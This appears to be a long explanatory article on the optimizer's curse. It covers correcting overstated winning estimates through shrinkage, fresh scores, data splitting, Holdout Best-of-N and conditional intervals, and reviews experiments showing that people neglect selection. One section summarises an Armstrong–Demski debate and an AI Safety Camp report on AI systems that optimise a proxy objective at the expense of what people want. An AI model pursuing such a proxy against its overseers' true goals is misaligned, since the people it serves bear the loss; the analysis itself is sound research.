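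Noah Haber, one of the contest's winners, had proposed a more mechanical rule that models the uncertainty in every input and ranks programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of the resulting distribution. GiveWell rejected this because its inputs are already conservative, so the rule would penalise uncertain programmes twice. The hospital's figures support that objection but also show that a fixed percentile is a poor substitute for a prior. If the director uses the raw score and its error for the plan that scored 22, the 20th percentile is 18.6, which is still far too high. If the director uses the corrected value and its remaining uncertainty, the 20th percentile is 12.3, which is too low.

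GiveWell prefers to adjust inputs because people have a better sense of what a pill might do to someone's income than of how cost-effective a deworming programme ought to be. But analysts can miss an input. GiveWell found that it had been averaging very noisy tests of whether mosquitoes survive insecticide, which had led it to reduce the estimated benefit of bed nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It thinks the difference is mostly noise, and that it may have sent too little money to Chad.

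Outside reviewers have mixed views of GiveWell's adjustments. SoGive's *Economic losers* says that the income gains from deworming are not statistically significant, but that GiveWell's discount is large enough to allow for this. SoGive still rates deworming at only 6 to 10 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, compared with GiveWell's 12 to 19 times, largely because some of the gains may come at other people's expense. GiveWell's model omits this possibility, and a discount for noise would not reliably correct the omission. *GiveWell's approach to supplementary adjustments uses questionable priors* points out that shrinking an estimate toward zero is sceptical only if the estimate is of a benefit. When GiveWell shrinks an uncertain estimate of a programme's harm, it makes the programme look better.

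GiveWell admits that it cannot show its discounts bring it closer to the truth, because it rarely observes the true values.

### Errors where the search ends up

Shrinkage can fail even with a well-chosen prior and a good measure of the typical error if selection leads to unusual plans. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become a worse guide to a goal once people use it to pursue that goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

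Regressional Goodhart is the loss that arises because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. The simplest model of it adds normal noise to the true value, as in the hospital example, and shrinkage was designed for this case. Extremal Goodhart occurs when extreme values of the measure come from conditions in which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so the link between readings and storm damage in ordinary weather would be misleading in a hurricane.

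In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal. For example, a company that builds many windmills on a windy site may slow the wind there. Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. If a hospital department head learns how the director scores plans and gets a bigger budget for each approved plan, the department's plans may start to score well for reasons unrelated to waiting times.

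*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how badly an error model can fail in the extremal case. It examines a common way of choosing a policy, such as a rule for assigning patients to treatments. Analysts fit a model to past data, use it to find the policy with the best predicted results, and then forecast that policy's gains with the same model or another one. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers of this general kind published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024. All but two forecast the gains with a model, and 35 of them used the same model that had chosen the policy.

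When the papers defended this, they usually said that the model was accurate or gave stable results. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the forecast is entirely wrong even though the model is accurate and stable and there are two further safeguards, random assignment in the historical data and a second model fitted to separate data.

The same example can be set in the hospital. Suppose the minutes saved rise steadily with the share of night staff who move to the front desk, reaching 20 minutes at 99%. At 100%, the saving falls to zero, because nobody is left to treat patients. The hospital has tried every share equally often, at random, and has unlimited data. It fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line slopes upward, so the hospital moves everyone to the front desk, expecting to save about 20 minutes, and saves none.

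Across all the shares the hospital has tried, the line's typical error is only 1.2 minutes. A second line fitted to new data would be identical, so it would confirm the forecast. If the collapse came even closer to 100%, the line would be more accurate on average and the overstatement would be slightly larger.

Shrinkage would barely help. The true savings across all the shares have a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 5.8, so a typical error of 1.2 gives an α of 0.96. The forecast would shrink only from 19.9 to 19.5. The director would have measured the prior and the average size of the errors correctly, but the error at the one point the search selects is nearly 20 minutes.

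Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden collapse is unlikely when only one quantity varies, but they argue that a search can find errors in many more places in real problems, because people differ in dozens of ways and some combinations are rare in the data. A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve this. When data are limited, analysts have to keep it from fitting noise, usually by penalising large coefficients, and the penalty creates other errors.

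In the second example, refugees can go to city A or city B, and their chances of finding work depend on a personal characteristic but not on the city. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the data can't show clearly whether the characteristic helps everywhere or only in B. The penalised model attributes part of the effect to the characteristic in both cities and part to B alone. It therefore predicts that some refugees would do better in A, and forecasts a nonexistent gain from sending them there. Models fitted to separate samples divide the effect in the same way, so their predictions agree and their error is, in the terms used earlier, shared across evaluators.

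Bastani and colleagues also simulated a real application, matching refugees with American cities. Two research teams had proposed using predictive models to do this, and had forecast that employment would rise by 22% to 75%. The simulation had 43 locations and 33,000 past refugees for the models to learn from, and no way of matching people to places could raise expected employment. A method like one team's still estimated gains of around 60%.

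These results do not show that the real matching programmes fail. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both teams before publishing it, and one team responded with new estimates that did not use a model to fill in missing outcomes. Bastani and colleagues say this new work rigorously establishes the gains. Such estimates use only refugees who had already been randomly assigned to the city the new policy would pick. They are unbiased if the probability of each assignment is known, but very noisy when there are many cities.

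### Checking corrected values against outcomes

A person who can't be sure of the prior or the error model might hope to learn from experience. This was a central issue in an exchange between two AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski, about AI systems that pursue a written objective that only roughly matches what people want. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) proposed giving such a system a probability distribution over the objectives people might really have. Armstrong wrote that if the distribution properly reflected human uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

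Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves at least regressional Goodhart. The proof that corrected values do not disappoint assumes that the prior is right. A weaker assumption, called realizability, is that at least one of the reasoner's hypotheses is true. Demski thinks even this is unrealistic, because the world is far more complicated than any model a reasoner inside it could write down.

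Demski argues that people need calibration. Estimates are calibrated if nobody could improve them by raising or lowering all estimates of a given size. Bayesian reasoning does not guarantee calibration when the hypotheses are wrong. Suppose the director who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 6 minutes is certain of it. Year after year, plans that scored 22 turn out to be worth about 4 minutes less than their corrected value of 18.3. The director still corrects the next 22 to 18.3, because the model allows for bad luck but not for a mistaken prior. Someone who paid attention to the record would subtract another 4 minutes.

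The hospital can discover this from the plans it has carried out, without results from rejected ones, because corrected values should be right on average among plans with a given score. But it needs several of them. If luck makes each plan's measured result vary by about 5 minutes, the hospital would need roughly seven completed plans for an average shortfall of 4 minutes to reach twice its standard error. GiveWell would have to wait much longer to check its deworming forecast, which assumes that the benefits last for 40 years of working life.

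Demski notes that calibration offers little protection against extremal Goodhart, because a reasoner has seen few extreme cases to learn from. Adversarial Goodhart seems to call for some randomness in the choice, since an opponent who can predict exactly which option will win can prepare for it.

Demski also doubts that averaging over many imperfect objectives makes it safe to pursue the average as hard as possible. Suppose an AI system gives 40% weight to what the hospital really wants and 60% to mistaken versions of it. A plan that gains 10 points on each mistaken version and loses 12 on the right one has an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or 1.2 points, so the system carries it out. Demski argues that in the worst case, the system can lose everything on the true objective unless that objective's weight is above one half.

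Armstrong replied that this holds only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If people lose a great deal when something essential is missing, the loss on the right objective might be 100 points instead of 12, and the system would reject the plan. Armstrong agreed that the right answer must be among the system's hypotheses (realizability), but planned to guarantee this by defining human preferences as the result of a specified procedure. Armstrong added that an AI system need not foresee every problem, as long as it would recognise one as a problem when it arose.

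Demski accepted that extra information of this kind would reduce the problem but was not sure it would remove it, partly because people's preferences may not fit any single objective exactly. The two agreed that Bayesian reasoning needs correct information about where the measure is likely to fail, as well as an expression of uncertainty.

Four years later, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, examined the same question in its *AISC team report* (2023). The team found that Bayesian reasoning does beat regressional Goodhart when beliefs are ideal. When beliefs are estimated, the corrected value only approximates the correct one, and picking the plan with the highest corrected value selects for errors in that approximation. The team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. The prior that was twice too wide is a simple example, since the overstatement it left still grew with the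 number of plans.

The team hopes that the second-level problem is usually smaller than the original one, as it was in the hospital. It doubts that adding a second prior over possible mistakes in the first prior would help, because a director who could describe those mistakes well enough to model them should have set a better prior to begin with.

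## Correcting without a prior

A director without a trustworthy prior can have the winning plan scored a second time. This requires no assumption about how good plans usually are, but the new score's error must be unrelated to the errors in the scores used to pick the winner.

### A fresh score for the winner

Suppose the hospital picks the plan with the highest of its 100 scores, and an analyst who took no part in the first round then evaluates that plan alone. Call the winning plan w and its fresh score V′. The first 100 scores settle which plan w is. If the analyst's error averages zero for every plan and is independent of those scores, it still averages zero for the plan they picked:

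average of (V′ − μ_w) = 0.

With the hospital's figures, the winner's first score averages 22.5 minutes, while its true value and its fresh score both average 14.5. The fresh score matches the winner's true value on average for any set of true values and any number of plans.

The director has to use the fresh score by itself. Averaging it with the first score gives 18.5 minutes and keeps half of the first score's overstatement. If the director rescored the top five plans and took the one with the highest fresh score, that would be a new selection, and the director would have to score the winner again.

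A fresh score is also noisy. Its error has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, compared with 2.4 minutes for a score shrunk with the right prior. The hospital would need to average about three fresh scores to be as accurate.

If the two scores share part of their error, picking the highest first score favours plans whose shared error is high, and that error appears again in the fresh score, V′. Suppose half of the hospital's error variance is shared. V′ is then too high by 4.0 minutes on average, half of the original 8.0. If the hospital reruns the same scoring model and gets the same number, all of the error is shared and the average bias stays at 8.0 minutes.

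### Splitting the data

An analyst who can't collect new scores can split the existing data, choose a plan on one half and judge it on the other. The choice is worse, however, because it uses less data. Halving the data behind each plan's score raises the standard deviation of its error from 4 minutes to 5.7 and lowers the value of the winner of 100 plans from 14.5 minutes to 13.5. Andrews and colleagues found a larger loss in simulations based on a trial of job training at 13 sites. Choosing a site on half of the data lowered the average earnings gain at the chosen site by $514, or more than a quarter.

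Cross-fitting swaps the roles of the two halves and averages the results. This uses all the data for evaluation, but each choice of plan is still based on only half the data, and the two choices may differ.

Analysts can also use many smaller blocks and leave out one at a time. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, describe the trade-off for decisions that a computer optimises from data. With a few large blocks, each choice uses noticeably less data, so the estimate is somewhat pessimistic. Leaving out single observations largely avoids this, but the computer must solve the problem again for each observation. They instead calculate the bias from a formula, but this requires detailed knowledge of how the decision depends on the data.

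### Holdout Best-of-N

AI judges make it easy to score plans repeatedly. A language model may give the same plan a slightly different score on each run, so a developer can collect a table with several scores for each plan. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies what a developer can learn from such a table about a policy of picking the plan with the highest average score.

Their basic example has three columns of scores. The first two columns choose a winner, and the third judges it. Columns 2 and 3 then choose and column 1 judges, and finally columns 3 and 1 choose and column 2 judges. The estimate is the average of the three judgments. Here it is for two hospital plans with invented scores:

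| Columns used to choose | Plan A's average | Plan B's average | Winner | Winner's held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15.0 | 12.5 | A | 12 |
| 2 and 3 | 11.0 | 13.5 | B | 12 |
| 3 and 1 | 16.0 | 13.0 | A | 10 |

Plan A's scores are 20, 10 and 12, and plan B's are 12, 13 and 14. If we use all three scores both to choose a plan and to estimate its value, we choose plan A and estimate 14.0. If we instead hold out the first, second and third scores in turn, and each time choose the plan with the higher average on the other two, the chosen plans' held-out scores are 12, 10 and 12, which average 11.3. This average estimates how well choosing on two scores works, not the value of plan A.

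The table has K scores per candidate, and the policy uses J per candidate. Shah and Li prove that an exactly unbiased estimate of the policy's value exists if and only if J is less than K. The theorem assumes that all scores are independent and that each candidate's score distribution stays the same, but the distributions can otherwise take any form.

The impossible half is easiest to see with two plans and one score each, where a score is either 0 or 1. Plan 1 scores 1 with probability μ₁, which is also its true value, and plan 2 with probability μ₂. If the policy picks the higher score and tosses a coin for ties, the average true value of its picks is

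(μ₁ + μ₂)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/2,

which contains μ₁ squared. But a formula that uses one score per plan has an average in which μ₁ appears only to the first power, since the score is 1 with probability μ₁ and 0 with probability 1 − μ₁. In general, K scores allow powers up to K, while the value of a policy that uses J scores contains the power J + 1.

The hospital therefore cannot use its three columns of scores to get an unbiased estimate for a policy that chooses on all three. It also cannot treat the two-score estimate as a lower bound, because adding scores occasionally leads to worse choices. In one of Shah and Li's examples, the average true value of the chosen candidate falls from 0.375 with one score per candidate to 0.344 with two.

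Requiring an unbiased estimate also reduces accuracy when nearly all the scores go into choosing. If errors are normal with standard deviation σ and J is K − 1, the worst-case mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) of the best unbiased estimate shrinks only in proportion to σ²/√K. Allowing some bias lets it shrink in proportion to σ²/K. For two equally good hospital plans with 100 scores each, an estimate that reuses all the scores typically misses by 0.40 minutes, including its bias, while Holdout typically misses by 0.72 minutes.

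Holdout is sometimes the more accurate of the two. With eight equally good candidates and 16 scores each, it had a smaller mean squared error when the policy chose among a random four, and a larger one when the policy chose among all eight. Holdout's disadvantage also largely disappears if the policy uses a small, fixed number of scores while the table grows.

If a policy picks a winner by scoring 100 plans three times each, scoring the winner once more gives an unbiased estimate for the full three-score policy. This takes 301 scores instead of 300. The theorem rules out such an estimate only when the table of scores is fixed, so that no new score can be added.

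All of this depends on independent scores. Shah and Li also consider errors with a part that stays with a candidate in every column. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in two scores of the same candidate, the held-out score keeps, on average, this fraction of the error in the average that chose the winner:

Jρ / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With one selection score and a correlation of 0.5, the fraction is a half, as in the fresh-score example. With three selection scores it is three quarters, because averaging cancels the separate errors but not the shared one. In the hospital example, going from one selection score to three would raise the winner's true value from 14.5 minutes to 15.1, but it would also raise the overstatement in the held-out score from 4.0 minutes to 4.5, because the shared error would account for more of the difference between plans' average scores.

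Shah and Li simulated this using true values between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.22. The held-out scores overstated the winners' true values by 0.055 when the correlation was 0.1 and by 0.183 when it was 0.4. A single table of scores is not enough to establish that the correlation is zero.

The paper defines a plan's "true value" as the average score the judge would give it over infinitely many runs, so if an AI judge overrates front-desk plans on every run, Holdout does not correct that error. The experiments use only synthetic scores, so they do not show how independent a real judge's scores are.

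### Intervals for the winner

Andrews and colleagues correct the winning estimate without new data. They assume the errors are roughly normal and their sizes are known, but make no assumptions about the true values.

A plan wins only if its score is higher than the runner-up's. Given that it won, its score therefore follows a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The conditional method finds the true value at which half of the remaining curve would lie above the winner's actual score. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Repeating the calculation with 2.5% and 97.5% in place of half gives the ends of a 95% interval.

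If the hospital's winner scored 22 minutes and the runner-up 16, the corrected estimate for the winner is 21.6, because a lead of 6 minutes leaves little to correct. The estimate drops to 17.7 if the runner-up scored 20, and to 11.7 if it scored 21. If the runner-up scored 21.9, the estimate is about −89 minutes, which is absurd. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* describes the same difficulty using p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if an option had no effect. At the 10% level, the paper's conditional test detects an effect only if the winner's p-value is less than a tenth of the next smallest.

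An older method, projection, makes the interval wide enough to cover the true values of all 100 plans at once. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid that applies the conditional calculation but confines the answer to a slightly wider projection interval. The table applies each method to a winner at 22 and a runner-up at 20, which is about the usual gap between the top two of 100 plans.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
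|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.0 | 14.2 to 29.8 |
| Conditional | 17.7 | −8.0 to 29.2 |
| Projection | 22.0 | 8.1 to 35.9 |
| Hybrid | 17.7 | 5.9 to 29.4 |

If all 100 plans were worth 12 minutes, an uncorrected interval would contain the winner's true value only 8% of the time. The conditional interval contains the winner's true value on 95% of the occasions when a particular plan wins. The hybrid interval is guaranteed to contain it at least 95% of the time only across all occasions, whichever plan wins. Both guarantees hold for any set of true values, so both intervals are much wider than the 9.6 to 19.0 minutes that shrinkage gives with the hospital's prior.

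A disappointing follow-up can have causes other than the curse, as the job-training trial, JOBSTART, shows. At the winning site, San Jose, young people who had dropped out of high school earned over $6,500 more in two years than a control group. When the US Department of Labor tried to copy the programme at 12 other sites, participants earned $1,135 less than the control groups. In simulations based on the original trial, the uncorrected estimate for the winning site was too high between 85% and 90% of the time, typically by nearly $2,000. But San Jose's lead in the actual trial was so large that the corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme really did work less well elsewhere, although they had to reconstruct the original standard errors.

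The correction mattered more when the options were neighbourhoods in 50 American urban areas and the goal was to pick those where poor children later earned the most. Without correction, moving from an average neighbourhood to a chosen one appeared to raise a child's adult income by 12.3 percentile points. The hybrid method lowered that estimate to 10.3 and the conditional method to 8.2. The average interval width rose from 1.1 points without correction to 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the conditional one. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers an alternative that also gives reasonably narrow intervals for options that nearly won.

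### Which correction works when

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared these methods in simulated experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. Their main simulations had two options and 20 to 100 participants. They measured the gap between the options in standard deviations of individual outcomes (Cohen's d). The table shows results calculated from the same assumptions with 50 people per option, along with the correction that Berman and colleagues recommend for removing the overstatement.

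| True gap (d) | Overstatement without correction | Value lost, choosing on all data | Value lost, choosing on half | Recommended correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.000 | 0.000 | Cross-fitting |
| 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.048 | Cross-fitting |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.019 | Cross-fitting |
| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 | None |

They recommend choosing by the uncorrected estimates from all the data at every gap. An experimenter can follow both recommendations by using all the data to choose and cross-fitting only to forecast, but the forecast then describes choices made on half the data.

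When the options are equally good, cross-fitting also gives confidence intervals that are too narrow if they use the usual variance formula. A lucky result for one option in the first half makes that option win there, and also raises its score when the second half picks it. The two estimates are therefore correlated, and the variance of their average is 32% larger than the formula gives. Berman and colleagues prefer simple splitting for intervals when options are tied, and the hybrid method when the gaps between options are moderate and the target is the chosen option's true value.

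Another simulation was matched to Optimizely, a platform on which companies compare versions of a web page. It had 5,700 visitors and 2 to 10 versions, each with an 82% chance of having no effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias with few versions. With more versions, shrinkage and the bootstrap, which estimates the bias by repeatedly resampling the data, became more competitive. Choosing by the raw averages still lost the least value.

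A correction can make a decision harder by adding noise. A company with a well-tested page may want strong evidence before replacing it, and a noisier estimate of the new page's performance may no longer provide that. Correcting a forecast also doesn't improve the choice itself. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) therefore propose choosing policies partly for their chance of passing a later test on separate data, which favours smaller changes to current practice.

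### Launched A/B tests

Technology companies face the optimizer's curse whenever they launch features that did well in A/B tests, experiments that show a new version to randomly chosen users. Lee and Shen's *Winner's Curse* (2018) addresses the bias in the estimated total effect of such features. The errors in the launched features' estimates tend to be positive, so they add up in the total instead of largely canceling, as they would without selection.

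Gelman's *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”* discusses an Airbnb blog post on the subject and instead recommends a hierarchical model, which is a form of shrinkage. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (Kessler, 2024), from Amazon, shows that standard estimates can greatly overstate what a product group has achieved and so distort how a company divides resources between groups. A Bayesian estimate avoids this if its prior is right.

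Repeating every test would provide fresh scores, but Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, call this prohibitively expensive. They used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples to check how well different estimates predicted the second result. Compared with the raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error by 12%, and a version that shrinks extreme results less reduced it by 21%. Some error would remain even with perfect estimates, because the repeated tests were noisy too.

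The better method barely corrects the most extreme results. This makes sense if a few features have exceptionally large effects and the measurement errors are normally distributed. It would be dangerous for the hospital if its highest scores came from someone entering seconds as minutes.

### Costs and guarantees compared

| Method | What it requires | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
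| Shrinkage | The right prior and error model | Corrected values are right on average for any given scores | A wrong prior can leave an overstatement that grows with N |
| Fresh score | A new score with an independent, unbiased error | The winner's new score is right on average | Another evaluation, and the noise in it |
| Splitting | Enough data to divide | The held-out estimate is right on average | A worse choice if only part of the data decides |
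| Holdout Best-of-N | Several independent scores per candidate | An unbiased value for a policy that uses fewer scores than the table holds | Often more noise, and no estimate for one particular plan |
| Hybrid interval | Roughly normal errors of known size | At least 95% of intervals contain the winner's true value | Wide intervals |

The director can combine a fresh score with shrinkage. If a plan first scored 22 and an independent fresh score was 12, the same formula would lower its corrected value from 14.3 to 13.7 minutes.

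The hospital can also use fresh scores to test the prior long before it sees any results. If the prior is right, plans that first scored 22 should average 14.3 when independent analysts score them again. If the director's prior is twice as wide as it should be, about six fresh scores would usually be enough to show that the corrected value is 4 minutes too high. The hospital could run this test even on plans it never carries out. But if the first and second analysts make the same mistake, the prior could pass the test and the forecast could still be too high.

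## Whether people allow for selection unprompted

Every correction described so far depends on someone noticing that the winning score needs one. A director who has never heard of the optimizer's curse might still lower the 22 minutes out of ordinary caution, and a formula would then add little. But in most of the experiments that psychologists and economists have run on this question, many people showed selection neglect, meaning they judged a selected item as if nobody had selected it.

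### Choosing from one's own estimates

In four experiments for *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* (2018), Jordan Tong, Daniel Feiler and Anastasia Ivantsova asked people to estimate house prices, job candidates' scores or the amount of money in a jar. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, people who judged one item at a time were generally right on average, but they overestimated the item they thought was the most valuable in a set. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes one experiment in which people read listing sheets from recent home sales, chose the house they thought had sold for the most, and then estimated its price. Their estimates were too high compared with estimates of single houses that the researchers had assigned at random.

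A director who shrank every score correctly and one who used the raw scores would both be right on average about a plan drawn at random, so being right on average about single items doesn't show whether people shrink their estimates. The two directors would differ only on the winner, which the one using raw scores would overestimate. The participants, both students and managers, were too optimistic about the winner, so they had not shrunk their estimates enough. Their overestimates also grew when there were more options, when the true values were closer together and when the values were more uncertain, as the theory predicts for raw scores.

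In a later experiment, people overestimated the houses they went on to choose even before they had made the choice. If the overestimate arose only because people talk themselves into liking whatever they have chosen, it should appear only after the choice. Feiler advises picking the option that looks best and then expecting less of it.

### Misreading the evidence

Feiler and Tong (2022), in *From Noise to Bias*, studied people who choose a new product, forecast its demand and decide how much of it to make. In their model, the information about each product predicts demand imperfectly, and people also randomly read it a little too favourably or unfavourably. They use their reading as the forecast, with too little allowance for the uncertainty behind it. In five experiments, Feiler and Tong found evidence for this account. Forecasts were unbiased for products considered singly but too high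 for the products people chose to launch.

To test whether misreading caused the overestimation, the experimenters made the information more complicated without changing what a Bayesian would conclude from it. People's readings became noisier, and they overestimated their chosen products by more.

Feiler and Tong also found that, under certain conditions, a company can earn more by launching a product at random than by choosing one. In an invented example, a company has ten possible products, each of which would sell 1,000 units, and it makes as many units as it forecasts. The forecasts have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 200 units. The company earns $2 on each unit it sells and loses $8 on each unit left over. If it launches a product at random, its forecast is too low as often as too high, and it earns about $1,200 on average. If it launches the product with the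 highest forecast, it makes about 300 units too many on average and loses about $460. Choosing by forecast can't find a better-selling product here because all ten sell equally well, and it lowers profit because the company bases production on the winning forecast, which is usually too high.

A second independent forecast of the chosen product significantly reduced the overconfidence, even when both people had the same information. Like any fresh score, the second forecast repeats only the errors the two people share. A second analyst who reads the same report on a hospital plan repeats the report's mistakes, but not the first analyst's misreading of it. If analysts misread complicated reports more often, a second reader removes a larger share of the overstatement in those cases.

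### Information that people do not see

People who choose for themselves have at least looked at the options they reject, but someone shown only another person's selection must also think about what is missing. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people do this when they know exactly how the selection works.

A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants could earn up to €18 by estimating their average. Each participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. After a high guess, the computer showed all the remaining numbers above 100, and added lower ones only if needed to make up a total of three. After a low guess, it did the reverse. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. After a high guess, any hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90, so a sensible participant would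 count it as 70, the average of the three.

In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130, while two other numbers stayed hidden. Counting each hidden number as 70 brings the estimate down to 110, but the participants' mean answer was 119.4. A control group had the same information, but their screen showed a 70 in place of each hidden number, and their mean answer was 109.8.

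Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the average of the visible numbers alone. Neglect averaged 0.49 in the main group of 74 people, but few individuals consistently made half the correction. Across three versions of the task with 224 participants, 60% were best described as either fully correct or fully neglectful, and 51 people, nearly a quarter of all participants, were fully neglectful. Many of the others were inconsistent across tasks, but on average they also leaned toward the visible numbers. Neglect was more common in an earlier experiment that Enke (2017) ran with 78 students. Of the 48 who faced the selection problem, about 40% were roughly correct and most of the rest ignored the missing numbers entirely.

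Most participants could do the arithmetic. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers known to be all above 100 or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. Most of those who failed to allow for selection seem never to have thought about the hidden numbers.

Two other groups support this explanation. In both, a number hidden after a high guess was always 70, but the visible numbers differed. One group might see 130 four times, while the other might see 150, 104, 148 and 114. Neglect averaged 0.13 in the group with simple numbers and was 0.2 to 0.3 higher in the group with awkward ones. The awkward numbers did not make the hidden numbers harder to work out, so they probably distracted people from asking what was missing.

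When the instructions and the screen reminded people to pay attention to the numbers they were not shown, average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Practice with feedback did not help: people who had done six earlier tasks, and learned the right answer after each, neglected the hidden numbers as much as anyone else. Seeing other people's answers did not help either. In the earlier experiments, participants could revise their answers after seeing those of two others with the same information, but they mostly kept their own.

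This last result is consistent with the benefit of a second forecast in Feiler and Tong's experiments. A second forecast can cancel one person's misreading even if nobody understands the problem, but Enke's participants had to decide for themselves whether somebody else was right, and that person may also have ignored the hidden numbers. A hospital that wants the benefit of a second score would therefore do better to decide in advance how to use it than to show it to the director as advice.

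### Learning from projects that others chose

The missing items in Enke's task were numbers. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) studied investors who see outcomes only for the projects that other people chose to carry out.

Their laboratory experiment had 192 participants. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice totalled at least 22. An investor saw one of the dice and could pay €1 for a return of €3.40 if the project succeeded. Investing was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 29%, which meant investing only after seeing a 9 or a 10. Participants knew how the dice determined success, but they also saw the results of projects in which two other people had invested after looking at different dice.

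Those results can be misleading. If an investor's die shows 6, the true chance of success is 15%. But suppose the other two people invest only when their own die shows 9 or 10. Among the projects they chose, those with a 6 on the first investor's die succeed 45% of the time, because another die was high. An investor who sees a 6 and takes 45% as the chance of success will invest.

In the last five rounds, participants who saw only the results of chosen projects invested for 36% of the possible die values, compared with 28% for participants who saw the results of all projects. The best rule is to invest for 20%, so even the second group invested too much, and selection can explain only the gap of 8 percentage points between the groups. In another group, one of the other people was replaced by a computer that knew all three dice and invested only in successes. The remaining participants then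 invested for 42% of the values. The computer's choices made the record look better, and participants who took it at face value made worse decisions.

The bias disappeared when all the investors looked at the same die. Participants then invested for 29% of the values, about the same as those who saw every project. Their record still contained only chosen projects, but those projects had been chosen on that die alone, so the success rate recorded for each value was accurate. For the same reason, the shrinkage formula does not depend on the number of candidates. In this experiment, selection misled people only when the selectors had used information that the investors could not see.

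In a second, online experiment, Barron and colleagues compared each person's investments with their choices between lotteries with stated probabilities, to separate mistaken beliefs from a taste for risk. The overwhelming majority of participants were at least partly naive about selection. They were less naive when the process behind the data was simpler, but the error remained.

### Judging an option that somebody else picked

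Someone who scores 100 plans and picks the one with the highest score should lower that score, and can compare it with the losing scores. The hospital's director, by contrast, has left both the scoring and the choosing to the AI system. How the director should allow for selection depends on whether they rely on the system's score or on an independent reading of the plan.

A director who accepts the score of 22 also accepts all of the overstatement in it. Tong and colleagues found that people who chose for themselves made the same mistake, but a director who doesn't see the 99 losing plans may find it harder to notice.

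If a director ignores the score and makes a fresh estimate from the plan itself, selection has not favoured the errors in that estimate, unless the director and the system tend to make the same mistakes. Knowing that the plan beat 99 others should then raise the director's opinion of it. Suppose the director's estimate is 18 minutes, with an independent error of the usual size. For a plan drawn at random, shrinking that estimate toward the prior mean of 10 gives 12.9. But the winner of 100 plans is worth 14.5 minutes on average, so the right figure for this plan is about 15.5, and a director who forgot about the selection would be too pessimistic.

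So a reviewer can sometimes be right not to discount a selected plan. But they should discount the score used to select it, and any part of their own judgment that shares that score's errors.

In the experiments on houses and new products, people chose for themselves. Enke's participants and those of Barron and colleagues dealt with information that others had selected, but none of them had to value a single option that had been picked for scoring best. A 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer, which Barron and colleagues cite, comes closer to this. It looked at investment companies that advertise only their best-performing funds, and found that both experts and novice investors failed to allow for this selection when they judged the funds. They were in the position of a director who accepts the winning score, since the companies had chosen which funds to advertise by their past returns.

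Some experienced people distrust such figures. Most of the financial officers in a survey that Rasmusen cites did, but they mainly blamed intentional overstatement or inexperience. Someone who holds that view might discount a rival department's forecast but accept an AI system's if the system seems to have no reason to exaggerate.

### What the laboratory tasks leave out

Enke's participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each task and worked with a handful of numbers, while a plan for an emergency department may run to many pages. Enke found that complicated information makes the error worse, as did Feiler and Tong, which suggests that long documents would too. More time might help, but probably not much. Slower participants in Enke's experiments did only slightly better, and if the relationship is causal, turning full neglect into a correct answer would take about four extra minutes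 per task.

The stakes were also small. Barron and colleagues multiplied theirs by ten halfway through the experiment, and they measured the gap of 8 percentage points in the rounds after the increase. This suggests that modest sums do not eliminate the problem, although participants had also seen more of the misleading record by then. A director whose job depends on the result might take more care.

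Expertise could reduce the overstatement even among people who never think about selection, because experts may make smaller errors. The managers and fund experts in these studies were still naive about selection. Experts might also learn from results, but immediate, exact feedback did not help Enke's participants, and the feedback a hospital gets is delayed and partly reflects luck.

In other ways, selection was easier to allow for in the laboratory than in real life. Enke's participants knew how the computer decided what to hide, whereas the director may not know whether the system drafted 10 plans or 1,000. Barron and colleagues didn't tell one additional group how the dice determined success, and that group invested even more than the group that knew. Once reminded of the hidden numbers, Enke's participants could easily work out that each was worth 70 on average. The same reminder might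 make the director think of the 99 rejected plans, but the director would still need a prior and the size of the scoring errors to know how far to lower the 22.

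## Overstatement measured when AI outputs are selected by score

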